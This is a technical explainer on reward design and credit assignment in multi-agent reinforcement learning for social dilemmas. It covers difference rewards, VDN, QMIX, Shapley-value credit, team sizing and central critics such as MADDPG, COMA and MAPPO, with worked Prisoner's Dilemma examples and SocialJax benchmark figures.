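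In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a common reward can train one agent to defect when the agents' payoffs are on different scales. If all of agent 1's payoffs are multiplied by 10, as if its designer had chosen a smaller unit, its own incentives stay the same. But its cooperation now lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises agent 2's by only 3, so the slope of the summed reward in p1 is −7. The common reward trains agent 1 to defect and agent 2 to cooperate, because that outcome totals 40 and mutual cooperation totals 33.

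With a factor of 3, the cost and the benefit cancel exactly. Willis and colleagues use that factor in one example, where they have to lower one payoff slightly to keep the game a social dilemma. When both agents cooperate in that game, they earn 9 and 3 before transfers and 6 each afterwards. Whether that split is fair depends on whether the 9 was really worth three times as much as the 3.

Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs does no such harm, since it leaves every slope unchanged, but it does matter for methods that compare rewards between agents. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three, so the defector looks like the victim when the raw sentences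 are compared.

Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's rewards by the lowest and highest values it has received so far in the episode. They designed this for methods that penalise inequality, but rescaling by each agent's full range would also undo the factor of 10. This would treat the gap between worst and best outcomes as equally important for every agent, and a designer would have to decide whether that is true of their agents.

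## Why is a common reward hard to learn from, and what helps?

An agent that receives the group's total reward can't easily separate its own contribution from everyone else's. Working out which agent's action caused a reward is called credit assignment. Du and colleagues add that partial observability makes this harder, because an agent then has little reliable information about what its co-players did.

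A seven-agent version of the running example shows how the problem depends on group size. Each agent either defects, which gains it 1, or cooperates, which gives the other six agents 3 to split. If k agents cooperate, the group total is 3k + (7 − k) = 7 + 2k. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating raises the total by 2, regardless of the number of agents.

### Noise grows with the group

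Suppose each agent's reward also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Variances add, so the noise in the sum of n rewards has a standard deviation of 2√n. That is 2.8 for two agents, 5.3 for seven and 20 for a hundred, while one agent's effect on the total stays at 2.

An agent can detect that effect by comparing the average total over m rounds in which it cooperated with the average over m rounds in which it defected. The standard error of the difference is 2√n·√(2/m). Reducing it to 1, half the size of the effect, takes m = 8n rounds of each kind, which is 16 with two agents, 56 with seven and 800 with a hundred. Rewarding agents with the average instead of the sum doesn't change these numbers, because it divides the effect and the noise by the same n.

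Teammates that are still exploring add to the noise. If the other six agents choose at random, their choices alone give the total reward a standard deviation of about 2.4. Without seeing those choices, an agent cannot distinguish their effects from those of chance events in the environment.

Sharing less of the reward reduces the noise but also shrinks the effect of cooperating. At a sharing ratio of 0.5, cooperation raises an agent's reward by 0.5 instead of 2, while the noise falls only from 5.3 to 3.2, so the benefit of cooperating is harder to detect. An action that affects only the agent's own reward, such as picking an apple that nobody else would have reached, keeps its full effect and becomes easier to detect.

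This fits the explanation that Guo and colleagues gave for Clean Up, where a sharing ratio of 0.5 beat a common reward. They found that agents cleaned about 110 river tiles under a common reward and 107 under the best sharing ratio, but the return was almost twice as high under the best ratio. The agents had learned to clean under both rewards, so the improvement probably came from better harvesting.

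### A limit that remains without noise

Bagnell and Ng proved a related result in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their global reward is the average of n individual rewards. Take any ε between 0 and 0.05 and any learning algorithm that uses only the global reward. Then there is a problem in which the algorithm needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

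trials to produce a policy within ε of the best possible average reward. The problem is very simple. It has one state and lasts one step, each agent has two actions, and each individual reward is 0 or 1 with no randomness.

The proof works by counting. Each trial returns one of n + 1 possible averages, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records, and a deterministic algorithm can end with at most that many different policies. Each agent has one right action out of two, so there are 2^n possible combinations of right actions. If m is too small, the algorithm's possible policies cannot include a good one for every combination.

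Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows in proportion to n, as in the noise calculation, but here the cause is how little information a single number carries. With natural logarithms, the bound is only 7 trials for 100 agents and about 2,800 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng suggest that a city with 100,000 traffic lights might need about 100,000 days of experience, much more than their bound proves necessary.

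If the learner also sees the individual rewards, the number of trials it needs grows only with log n. This result assumes that the learner knows which agents influence one another, that each agent has a limited number of these neighbours, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough. The learner estimates how each neighbourhood works and then finds the policy with the highest global reward, which can take a great deal of computation.

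A trainer that can see all seven payoffs can learn from them without first adding them up, while still aiming to maximise the group's total. Keeping that objective matters in a social dilemma, because training each agent to maximise its own reward would bring back defection.

Bagnell and Ng also tried a simpler method, training each agent directly on the rewards in its neighbourhood, on a task in which agents keep a ring of computers running. The number of examples needed hardly changed as the group grew to more than 100 agents, whereas with the global reward it rose roughly in proportion to the group's size. But the simpler method is not guaranteed to reach the best outcome for the group.

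### Lazy agents

A common reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes this happening when a single controller was trained to choose the actions of two agents. One agent became active and the other stayed "lazy". Once the first agent had a useful policy, exploration by the second hindered the first and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from exploring.

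They illustrate this with two footballers whose reward is the number of goals their team scores. If the stronger player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker from 10%, the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one. The weaker player learns to stop shooting, and so never gets the practice that might have improved its scoring rate.

Although a lazy agent can look like a free-rider, it idles because it has not learned that working would increase its reward. An agent with an individual reward may gain by staying in the orchard while others clean. Under a common reward, idling while useful work remains lowers the agent's own reward along with everyone else's. The lazy agent therefore needs better training, rather than the change in incentives that would fix free-riding.

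### Comparing the total with and without an agent

A difference reward removes everything from the group total that an agent did not affect. If G is the group total, agent i receives

D(i) = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i idle)

This idea comes from work by Wolpert and Tumer, who asked in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) what each of many separate learners should maximise so that the whole system does well. In the seven-agent game, an idle agent neither takes the 1 for itself nor provides the 3 for others:

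| Other agents cooperating | Total if agent 1 cooperates | Total if it defects | Total if it is idle | D(1) if it cooperates | D(1) if it defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

With a common reward, agent 1 might receive 19 after defecting and 9 after cooperating, and wrongly learn that defecting is better. Its difference reward is always 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

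Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, argue that an agent's reward should be "aligned" with the group's total and "learnable", meaning that the agent can readily see how its behaviour affects the reward. A common reward is aligned but hard to learn from, while an individual reward is easier to learn from but not aligned in a social dilemma. The difference reward D(i) is aligned because agent i's action does not affect its second term, so any change in that action alters D(i) and G by the same amount. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, rewards of this type clearly outperformed a common reward.

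The trainer has to know the group total in a situation that never occurred. In the matrix game, it can look this up. In Clean Up it can't, because without one cleaner the river would have been dirtier, fewer apples would have grown, and the other agents would have seen and done different things. The trainer needs either a simulator that it can rerun from the same point or a learned model of the game. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert notes that such reruns often take a lot of computation and looks for ways to avoid them.

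A rerun also has to use the same random events as the original run. If the noise in the two totals is independent, subtracting one from the other raises the standard deviation in the seven-agent example from 5.3 to more than 7, which makes the signal worse than the common reward. The trainer also needs a separate comparison for each agent, so larger groups need more simulation. The COMA method avoids reruns by using a critic to estimate a similar comparison.

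### Splitting a learned value

Sunehag and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no hypothetical totals. In value decomposition networks (VDN), each agent has a network that assigns a number, Q(i), to each of its possible actions, based on the agent's own observations and past actions. During training, the numbers for the chosen actions are summed:

Q(total) = Q(1) + Q(2) + … + Q(n)

The trainer adjusts all the networks together so that the sum of the Q(i) values predicts the team's future reward. When the agents act, each picks the action with its highest Q(i), which also maximises the sum, so they need no central controller.

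In the seven-agent game, values of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting add up to exactly 7 + 2k. VDN can therefore recover the difference rewards from the totals alone by fitting many rounds with different combinations of actions, as a regression separates the effects of several variables. This accounts for variation due to teammates' choices, but not for noise in the rewards. Bagnell and Ng's bound still applies because VDN learns only from the team's reward.

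Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-agent tasks, with ten runs of each. VDN did much better than a central controller or separate agents that learned from the team reward. In a game called Fetch, the team earns 3 when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it delivers one. Each agent's Q(i) generally rose before its own pickups and deliveries, although the reward never included information about which agent had earned it.

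With VDN, one agent still became lazy in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor when the two agents had separate networks. The agents solved the task when they shared network weights and had a label to tell them apart. But shared weights caused problems in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

A sum also cannot represent actions whose values depend on each other. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this example of a team reward:

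| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 1 | 8 |

Switching from A to B adds 1 to the reward if the other agent plays A, and 7 if it plays B. A sum of per-agent values can't represent this, because the switch has to add the same amount in both cases. The least-squares fit gives −1.5 when both play A, 2.5 when they play different actions, and 6.5 when both play B. B is still the better action under this fit, but 6.5 is too low for the reward when both play B. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step in which agent 1 chooses between this game and one that always pays 7. With VDN, the learned value of this game was about 6.5, so agent 1 chose the game that pays 7.

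Their own method, QMIX, learned the correct value and earned 8. It replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the agents' values in any way, provided that raising one agent's Q(i) never lowers Q(total):

∂Q(total)/∂Q(i) ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX allows no negative weights in the mixing network, which guarantees that each agent's best action is part of the best joint action. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the environment, so an agent's value can matter more in some states than in others. After training, the agents don't need the mixing network or the full state.

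QMIX still cannot represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time. If the 0 in the table becomes a 2, an agent's best reply to A is A and its best reply to B is B. The closest table that QMIX can represent has 4/3 in the three low cells and 8 in the fourth. That table still leads to the right choice, but Rashid and colleagues cite later work by Mahajan and colleagues showing that the restriction can prevent QMIX from learning the best policy.

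Cleaning a river is this kind of problem. One more cleaner is useless if too few others clean, valuable if it completes the group, and wasteful if enough are already there. If all the agents had to choose at once, neither method could represent the total exactly. In the full game, an agent can often see the river and who is working there, so its Q(i) can partly reflect how many others are cleaning.

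Both methods require a trainer that has the team's reward and every agent's observations and actions, and that can adjust all the networks together. QMIX, as Rashid and colleagues use it, also needs the full state. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, point out that value decomposition relies on a fully cooperative population, access to the agents' learning algorithms and a separate training phase. Agents with different owners are unlikely to meet these conditions.

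### VDN in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues report that VDN outperformed training on individual rewards in six of the nine SocialJax environments: Coins, the three Commons Harvest layouts, Mushrooms and the Prisoner's Dilemma arena. It did not do so in Clean Up, Coop Mining or Gift Refinement. In Clean Up, VDN agents cleaned about 14 river tiles, compared with 110 for agents trained on a common reward without decomposition and 9 for agents trained on individual rewards. In Gift Refinement, VDN agents received almost no gifts, while agents trained on the common reward without decomposition received 28 tokens.

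Guo and colleagues attribute the weak results in harder dilemmas to VDN's sum, which limits how well it can model interactions between agents. This explanation is plausible for Clean Up, where the value of cleaning depends on how many others clean. It is less convincing for Gift Refinement, because a sum can represent the value of a gift, which adds 2 to the group's total almost regardless of what the other agents do.

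The learning algorithm may also have mattered. VDN learns the values of actions, while the common-reward agents used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts action probabilities directly. Researchers could isolate the effect of the sum by running QMIX in the same environments, or by training agents with VDN's learning algorithm on a common reward without decomposition.

The result for Coins is also unclear. VDN agents collected about 15 coins of their own colour, and taking a coin of the other colour lowers the group's total by 1, so their return should be at most about 15. Agents with individual rewards achieved a return of 39. Either the two figures come from different runs or measures, or VDN did not outperform individual rewards in that game.

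### Dividing credit among coalitions

Difference rewards can give odd results when agents are interchangeable. Suppose 60 apples grow if at least three agents clean, and none grow otherwise. If exactly three clean, removing any one of them means no apples grow, so each has a difference reward of 60 and the three rewards add up to 180. If four clean, removing any one of them leaves the harvest unchanged, so all four receive 0. That reward is correct for each agent considered alone, but if all four respond by leaving, no apples grow.

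The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total among the agents so that their shares add up to it. An agent's Shapley value is the amount by which the total rises when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. With three cleaners, each is the last to join in a third of the orders, so it receives 20. With four, each is the third to join in a quarter of the orders, so it receives 15.

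This division is fairer, but it can reward useless work. An agent that joins three cleaners receives 15 even though the harvest does not grow. If the agent could have picked apples that would otherwise go to waste, the group is worse off. A difference reward would not encourage this, because when an agent changes its action, its difference reward always changes by the same amount as the group's total.

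Calculating an agent's share exactly requires the total reward for every possible coalition. For one agent in a group of seven, there are 64 possible coalitions of the others, and in a group of twenty there are 524,288. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a random sample of coalitions instead. Its critic takes the state and all the agents' actions as input, with zeros replacing the actions of agents outside the coalition, and estimates how much an agent adds. Training pushes the sum of the agents' estimated shares towards a prediction of the whole group's reward.

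The whole group is always present during training, so there is no data on what a smaller coalition would earn. Many ways of dividing the reward could fit the same totals, and it is uncertain how close the learned shares are to true Shapley values. Wang and colleagues did find that predators closer to their prey received more credit, but the correlation was modest (0.32).

The performance gain over COMA was also small. In the hardest version of a traffic game with up to 20 cars, the method avoided all collisions in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for COMA and 65.0% for independent learners. The theory assumes that every agent observes the full state and that merging two coalitions never lowers their combined value. The second assumption fails when extra agents get in each other's way.

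### Smaller teams in a larger population

A simpler remedy is to divide the population into teams and give a common reward only within each team. This reduces the noise, but the dilemma returns if the teams are too small. In the seven-agent game, an agent that cooperates in a team of k gives up 1 and gives its teammates 3·(k − 1)/6 in total. This raises the team's total only if k is greater than 3, so a team needs at least four agents.

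*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) compared different divisions of six agents in Clean Up, running each division eight times. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six. In the most common pattern, the single team had four cleaners and two apple pickers, while the smaller teams together had two cleaners and four pickers. The single team cleaned too much, which fits the idea that a common reward makes it hard to learn to harvest. With three teams of two, however, one team picked apples while the other two cleaned.

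The same researchers also trained 30 agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, where each agent could see its partner's team. When cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, agents in teams of six cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. When the partner's gain rose to 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders as well, although defecting would have earned their team more in any single meeting. Radke and colleagues call this an emergent convention, but the experiment does not establish what sustained it.

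In 2023, Radke and colleagues put all the agents in Clean Up on one team and varied their number. The team reward was highest with two or four agents and tended to fall in larger teams. With six agents, two cleaners kept working on the same stretch of river. The reward was an average per agent, so some of the decline may reflect more agents sharing one orchard. Agents' actions also tended to become more random as the team grew, which is better evidence of a learning problem.

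They explain the pattern with two opposing effects. With more teammates, someone is more likely to be eating an apple while an agent cleans, so cleaning coincides with a reward more often. But the average reward of a very large team hardly varies, and they conclude that it eventually carries no information about what any one agent did. That argument depends on averaging, since a sum would vary more as the team grew. The signal-to-noise calculation raises the same concern without assuming that rewards are averaged.

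Dividing a population into teams requires no simulator or access to the full state. The trainer only has to choose the teams and add up the rewards within each one. But the best team size depends on how many agents a job needs and who benefits from it. Radke and colleagues give no way to calculate that size in advance, so a trainer would have to try several.

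## Does a shared critic make agents cooperate?

A trainer with access to every agent can also give the critic information from all of them. Much of the literature credits such central critics with improving cooperation, but whether they do so in a social dilemma depends on whose reward they predict.

### What a critic contributes

A policy-gradient learner tries actions and makes the ones that turn out well more likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 cooperates with probability p1. After cooperating, it changes p1 by an amount proportional to 1/p1 times the value of the outcome. After defecting, the factor is −1/(1 − p1). Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely an unlikely action comes up. Averaged over agent 1's own choices, the update is

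p1 · (1/p1) · Q(cooperate) − (1 − p1) · (1/(1 − p1)) · Q(defect) = Q(cooperate) − Q(defect)

where Q is the value of each action.

The simplest learner values an action by the total reward that followed it. In a long episode, one such total is a poor estimate of the action's value. An actor-critic method therefore trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic predicts the total reward that will follow on average, and its prediction replaces some or all of the sampled total. The critic is often trained to match the reward just received plus γ times its own prediction for the next step, which is called bootstrapping.

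Most methods also subtract a baseline from Q, such as the critic's value estimate from before the agent acted. The difference is called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action cancels out of the formula above because it is subtracted from both Q terms. Subtracting it reduces noise in the updates without changing their average.

### A perfect critic can teach defection

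Let a1 and a2 equal 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Suppose agent 1 has a central critic that receives both actions and has learned agent 1's own payoffs without error:

Q1(a1, a2) = (1 − a1) + 3·a2

Agent 1's average update is then

Q1(1, a2) − Q1(0, a2) = 3·a2 − (1 + 3·a2) = −1

The slope is still −1 whatever agent 2 does. The critic has removed all uncertainty about agent 2's effect on the payoff, so agent 1 learns to defect with less noise.

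If the same network learns to predict the sum of the two payoffs, its values are Q(a1, a2) = 2 + 2·a1 + 2·a2, and the update becomes +2. The two cases have the same inputs and differ only in the reward used in the training target.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in passing in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that actor-critic methods with central critics still optimise each agent's own return, which in a social dilemma conflicts with the group's. A better critic of an agent's own reward would not remove that conflict, but it could help where an agent has not learned that cooperating would increase its own reward, as may have happened with the agents that never learned to eat green mushrooms.

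### MADDPG: one central critic for each agent

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, designed a method for agents whose rewards may differ or conflict. They called it multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. Each agent has an actor that receives only its own observation and outputs an action, usually a continuous one such as a movement. Each agent also has its own critic, which receives every agent's observations and actions. Training goes as follows:

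1. The agents act with some added noise. The trainer stores everyone's observations, actions and individual rewards in a buffer.
2. For agent i, the trainer draws a batch from the buffer and computes the target y = r(i) + γ·Q(i)(next observations, next actions). The next actions come from slowly updated copies of all the actors.
3. The trainer adjusts critic i to bring its predictions closer to y.
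4. The trainer holds the other agents' actions at their stored values and adjusts actor i so that its own action raises Q(i).
5. After training, the trainer discards the critics, and each actor runs on its own observation.

The only reward in agent i's target is r(i), so MADDPG doesn't change any agent's objective. It addresses a different problem, which is that the environment seems to a single learner to change as its co-players learn, making old experience misleading. When the critic receives every agent's action, the probability of each next state, given the current state and those actions, stays the same even as the policies change.

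Step 2 also requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues found that an agent could instead learn approximations of those policies from the others' observations and actions, and reach the same success rate. This relaxes the requirement only a little, because the agent still needs the others' observations.

In MADDPG's main cooperative test, a speaker sees which of three landmarks a listener should reach, and the listener sees the landmarks but not which one is the target. Both receive the same reward. MADDPG listeners reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. The DDPG speaker repeated one message, and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks.

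The critics were just as useful for competing. MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. The tests covered teams and contests between opposing sides, but no social dilemmas. Amato reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though its central critic is.

### COMA: one critic and a counterfactual

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, started from a team with a common reward. Their method, COMA, trains one critic to predict that reward for all the agents and uses it to estimate what each agent contributed. The advantage of agent i is

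A(i) = Q(state, all actions) − Σ π(i)(u) · Q(state, the others' actions, u)

where the sum runs over every action u that agent i could have taken, weighted by the probability π(i)(u) that its policy gives that action. The second term is therefore the expected value if the others had done what they did and agent i had chosen afresh.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the summed reward, agent 1's second term is 2 + 2·p1 + 2·a2. Subtracting it from Q cancels agent 2's action and leaves 2·(1 − p1) if agent 1 cooperated and −2·p1 if it defected. The table compares this with an ordinary advantage, the total minus its expected value, when both agents cooperate half the time. It also shows the result of applying COMA's formula to a critic that estimates agent 1's own payoff.

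| Agent 1, agent 2 | Total | Ordinary advantage | COMA, summed reward | Same formula, agent 1's own payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6 | +2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 4 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | −2 | −1 | +0.5 |

With the ordinary advantage, agent 1 learns nothing from a round in which it cooperated and agent 2 defected, whereas COMA gives it credit for cooperating in every such round. The counterfactual makes the learning signal clearer but doesn't make it favour cooperation. When the critic predicts agent 1's own payoff, the same formula credits defecting just as clearly.

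COMA resembles the difference rewards described earlier, but it compares an agent's action with the agent's usual behaviour, so nobody has to define an idle action. It also uses the critic to estimate the hypothetical total instead of rerunning the simulation. The accuracy of the comparison depends on the critic's predictions for actions the agent did not take, which may be poor for actions it rarely tries.

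Each actor receives its own history of observations and actions. The critic receives the state, the observation of the agent being evaluated and the other agents' actions. It outputs one value for each action the evaluated agent could take, rather than one for every joint action. The critic's target combines sums of rewards over different numbers of steps, each with a bootstrapped prediction of the later rewards added. The critic is used only during training, and the actors are kept afterwards.

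### MAPPO: a critic of the state

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adapts proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm Guo and colleagues used to compare sharing ratios. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) showed that MAPPO matched established methods with little tuning on four team benchmarks, including StarCraft and the card game Hanabi.

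The actor receives its agent's observation. The critic receives the global state, predicts the total future reward, and is trained to match the rewards that actually followed. If the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the trainer makes the actions the agents took more likely. PPO limits each change by giving no additional gain for moving an action's probability beyond a set proportion, which is 20% in SocialJax. According to the paper's supplementary materials, similar agents can share one actor and one critic, or each agent can have its own pair. The critic is again unnecessary after training.

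MAPPO's critic does not take actions as input, so it cannot separate one agent's contribution as COMA's does. Its signal corresponds to the ordinary advantage in the table above. Independent PPO differs from MAPPO only in that each critic receives its own agent's observation, so comparing the two can isolate the effect of the critic's information if the reward and training settings are the same.

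### A shared critic can mix rewards unnoticed

In one case, a critic can change what agents learn to pursue even if each keeps its individual reward. Suppose all the agents share a single critic that receives only the global state. Its input doesn't identify the agent, so training it on every agent's returns teaches it to predict their average.

PPO usually blends sampled rewards with the critic's predictions, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps after an action enters the update with weight γ^k. A fraction λ^k of that weight falls on the agent's own reward and the remaining 1 − λ^k on the group's average. SocialJax sets λ to 0.95, so the agent's own share drops below half for rewards that arrive 14 or more steps after the action.

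Such a critic would indirectly introduce reward sharing, most strongly for delayed effects such as the apples that grow after an agent cleans the river. The slope would remain −1 in the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma because it has no later rewards. Giving each agent its own critic, or adding an agent label to the critic's input, removes this reward sharing.

### When central and local critics give the same gradient

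It is natural to expect that a critic with more information will at least make a team with a common reward coordinate better. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average update is the same either way. Their proof compares a local critic, which receives one agent's history of observations and actions, with a central critic that receives every agent's history. It assumes that:

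- all agents receive a common reward;
- each critic is exactly right for the agents' current policies;
- the agents learn from data that those policies generated.

An agent's policy can depend only on what the agent has observed. A central critic may assign different values to the same action depending on what the other agents saw and did, but the agent's update averages over those cases, and a local critic has already learned that average.

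This is why a central critic does not help in the Climb Game. The critic can represent the reward of 11 exactly, but agent 1's update still averages over agent 2's early random play and so favours action 3. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, only a single controller choosing both actions reached 11.

The proof covers a common reward, but its averaging step also works for individual rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a perfect local critic of agent 1's own payoff gives 3·p2 for cooperating and 1 + 3·p2 for defecting, so the difference is again −1.

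### Why more information can mean more noise

The average update is the same with either critic, but individual updates can vary more with a central one. Suppose agent 2 cooperates half the time and the reward is the sum. When agent 1 cooperates, a local critic always gives 5, while a central critic gives 6 or 4, depending on what agent 2 does. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, the variance is never lower with a central critic than with a local one.

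Other agents' observations add variance too. In one of their examples, each of two agents sees a random bit and has to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. A local critic gives every guess a value of 0, which is correct because neither agent has any information about the other's bit. A central critic's values depend on which guesses match the bits, so they range from −10 to 10 with a variance of 50, but this variation doesn't help the agents guess better.

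This argument and the case for MADDPG seem to conflict because they rest on different comparisons. Lowe and colleagues argued that ignoring the other agents' actions makes gradients noisier. A raw sampled reward does vary with those actions, but a fully trained local critic has averaged that variation away.

COMA's baseline removes some of the extra variance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it removes all of it, because the agents' effects on the total add up. It can't remove all of it when the effects depend on each other. In a game from the same paper, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If both agents choose at random, a local critic gives cereal an advantage of 0.5 every time, while COMA gives it 1.5 when the other agent picks milk and −0.5 when it picks vodka.

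Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of exact critics is the weak point in practice. A local critic has to learn an average over teammates whose behaviour keeps changing, and it may lag behind. A central critic receives the teammates' actions directly and can often learn more accurate values sooner. Choosing between them therefore means trading errors in the critic against noise in the policy updates.

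### When a critic receives the true state

Many central critics receive the state of the environment instead of the agents' histories. The state is convenient because it is usually more compact than several long histories. But using it alone can bias the updates, making them wrong on average no matter how much data the trainer collects.

The problem arises under partial observability, when the same state can follow different histories. An agent may reach a state with or without having gathered information, and it will act differently and earn different rewards in each case. A critic that receives only the state has to give both cases the same value.

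Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, shows how large the error can be. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can open a door or listen, which gives a reward of −2 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Lyu and colleagues consider agents that listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. A state-only critic values listening at −18.175 wherever the tiger is. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns them 19.93 on average. The critic's value does not reflect what the agents have heard, so it gives them little reason to listen.

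The same could happen in Clean Up, where an agent sees only part of the map. A critic that receives the full state of the river does not account for whether an agent has gone to check the river, so it may undervalue checking.

The bias disappears if the agents can see the full state, and it is small if their latest observations contain nearly everything that matters for their next action. Lyu and colleagues point out that Foerster and colleagues' proof that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy holds only under full observability. They recommend giving the critic both the histories and the state, which makes it unbiased. In theory, this critic's updates have the highest variance, but it did well in most of their experiments because its values were easier to learn.

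### Central and local critics on team benchmarks

The early evidence favoured central critics. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues trained small teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft, with 35 runs of each method. Every method used the same common reward, including those with local critics, so the reward cannot explain the differences. The table gives the average percentage of battles won:

| Team | Better of two local critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
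| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The central critic helped in all four cases, and the counterfactual baseline added a further 4 to 10 percentage points. The local critics shared network layers with their actors and the central ones did not, so centralisation may not account for all of the improvement.

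Lyu and colleagues later tested more tasks and found much less difference. When the critics received histories, local and central versions performed about equally on most tasks. The central version was less stable on several, including Dec-Tiger and some navigation problems. In a maze that two agents had to cover, it led both to take the longer path instead of splitting up. In a game about catching a target, the central version fell behind when the grid was enlarged from 6 by 6 squares to 12 by 12.

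Central critics did not solve coordination problems either. In a game where two agents can push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for 100, agents trained with local or central history critics settled for the near target. Agents trained with a state-only critic reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this critic's bias happened to move the agents out of the poorer equilibrium, an effect a trainer could not rely on.

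They also suggest why the StarCraft results looked so good. Each unit sees what is near it, and distant units rarely affect what it should do next, so a state-only critic has little bias and is easy to train. In their own StarCraft tests, state-only critics did best in most scenarios. This advantage may not carry over to games where agents have to seek out information.

### MAPPO in SocialJax

Unlike these benchmarks, the SocialJax experiments use social dilemmas. Guo and colleagues report that MAPPO performed strongly in Clean Up and Mushrooms. It did worse than independent PPO with a common reward in the partnership layout of Commons Harvest and in Gift Refinement, and its training was less stable. They suggest that the central critic encourages prosocial behaviour and attribute the instability to the difficulty of learning from all the agents' observations at once.

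The reward matters more than the critic for interpreting these results. According to the settings in their appendix, MAPPO in Clean Up trained on the common reward. The appendix does not list its reward in the other eight environments, but the agents' behaviour gives some indication. The table shows the measure of cooperation that Guo and colleagues chose for each game:

| Environment and measure | Independent PPO, individual reward | Independent PPO, common reward | MAPPO |
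| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins: own-colour coins | 101 | 164 | 126 |
| Harvest, open: apples left | 0.9 | 23.7 | 18.5 |
| Harvest, closed: apples left | 1.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Harvest, partnership: apples left | 1.4 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Clean Up: river tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 | 134 |
| Coop Mining: gold mined | 298 | 522 | 571 |
| Mushrooms: blue ones eaten | 4 | 20 | 23 |
| Gift Refinement: tokens received | 0.03 | 28.4 | 20.2 |
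| Prisoner's Dilemma arena: "cooperate" tokens | 59 | 74 | 120 |

In every game except Coins, MAPPO's figure is either beyond the common-reward figure or closer to it than to the individual-reward figure. MAPPO probably used a common reward in most or all of these environments.

In Clean Up, switching independent PPO from individual rewards to a common reward raised the number of tiles cleaned from 9 to 110 without a central critic. MAPPO, which adds a central critic, reached 134, so the critic could have contributed at most 24 tiles. More cleaning also doesn't always mean a higher return, as the comparison of sharing ratios showed.

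Even that smaller difference may not come from the critic. In the Clean Up settings, MAPPO used 400 steps of experience per update, while independent PPO used 256,000. MAPPO's learning rate was also twice as high. Small batches and high learning rates both make training noisier, so they could account for some of the instability that Guo and colleagues attribute to the critic. They could also have affected the results in Harvest and Gift Refinement, if the settings there were similar.

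The most informative experiment would be to run MAPPO in Clean Up with individual rewards, which the published code supports through a single setting. If each agent had its own critic, the argument from the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that they would again leave the river dirty. If they shared one unlabelled critic, they might start cleaning, because that critic would feed the group's average reward into their updates.

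## What is gained by pooling observations or letting one controller choose every action?

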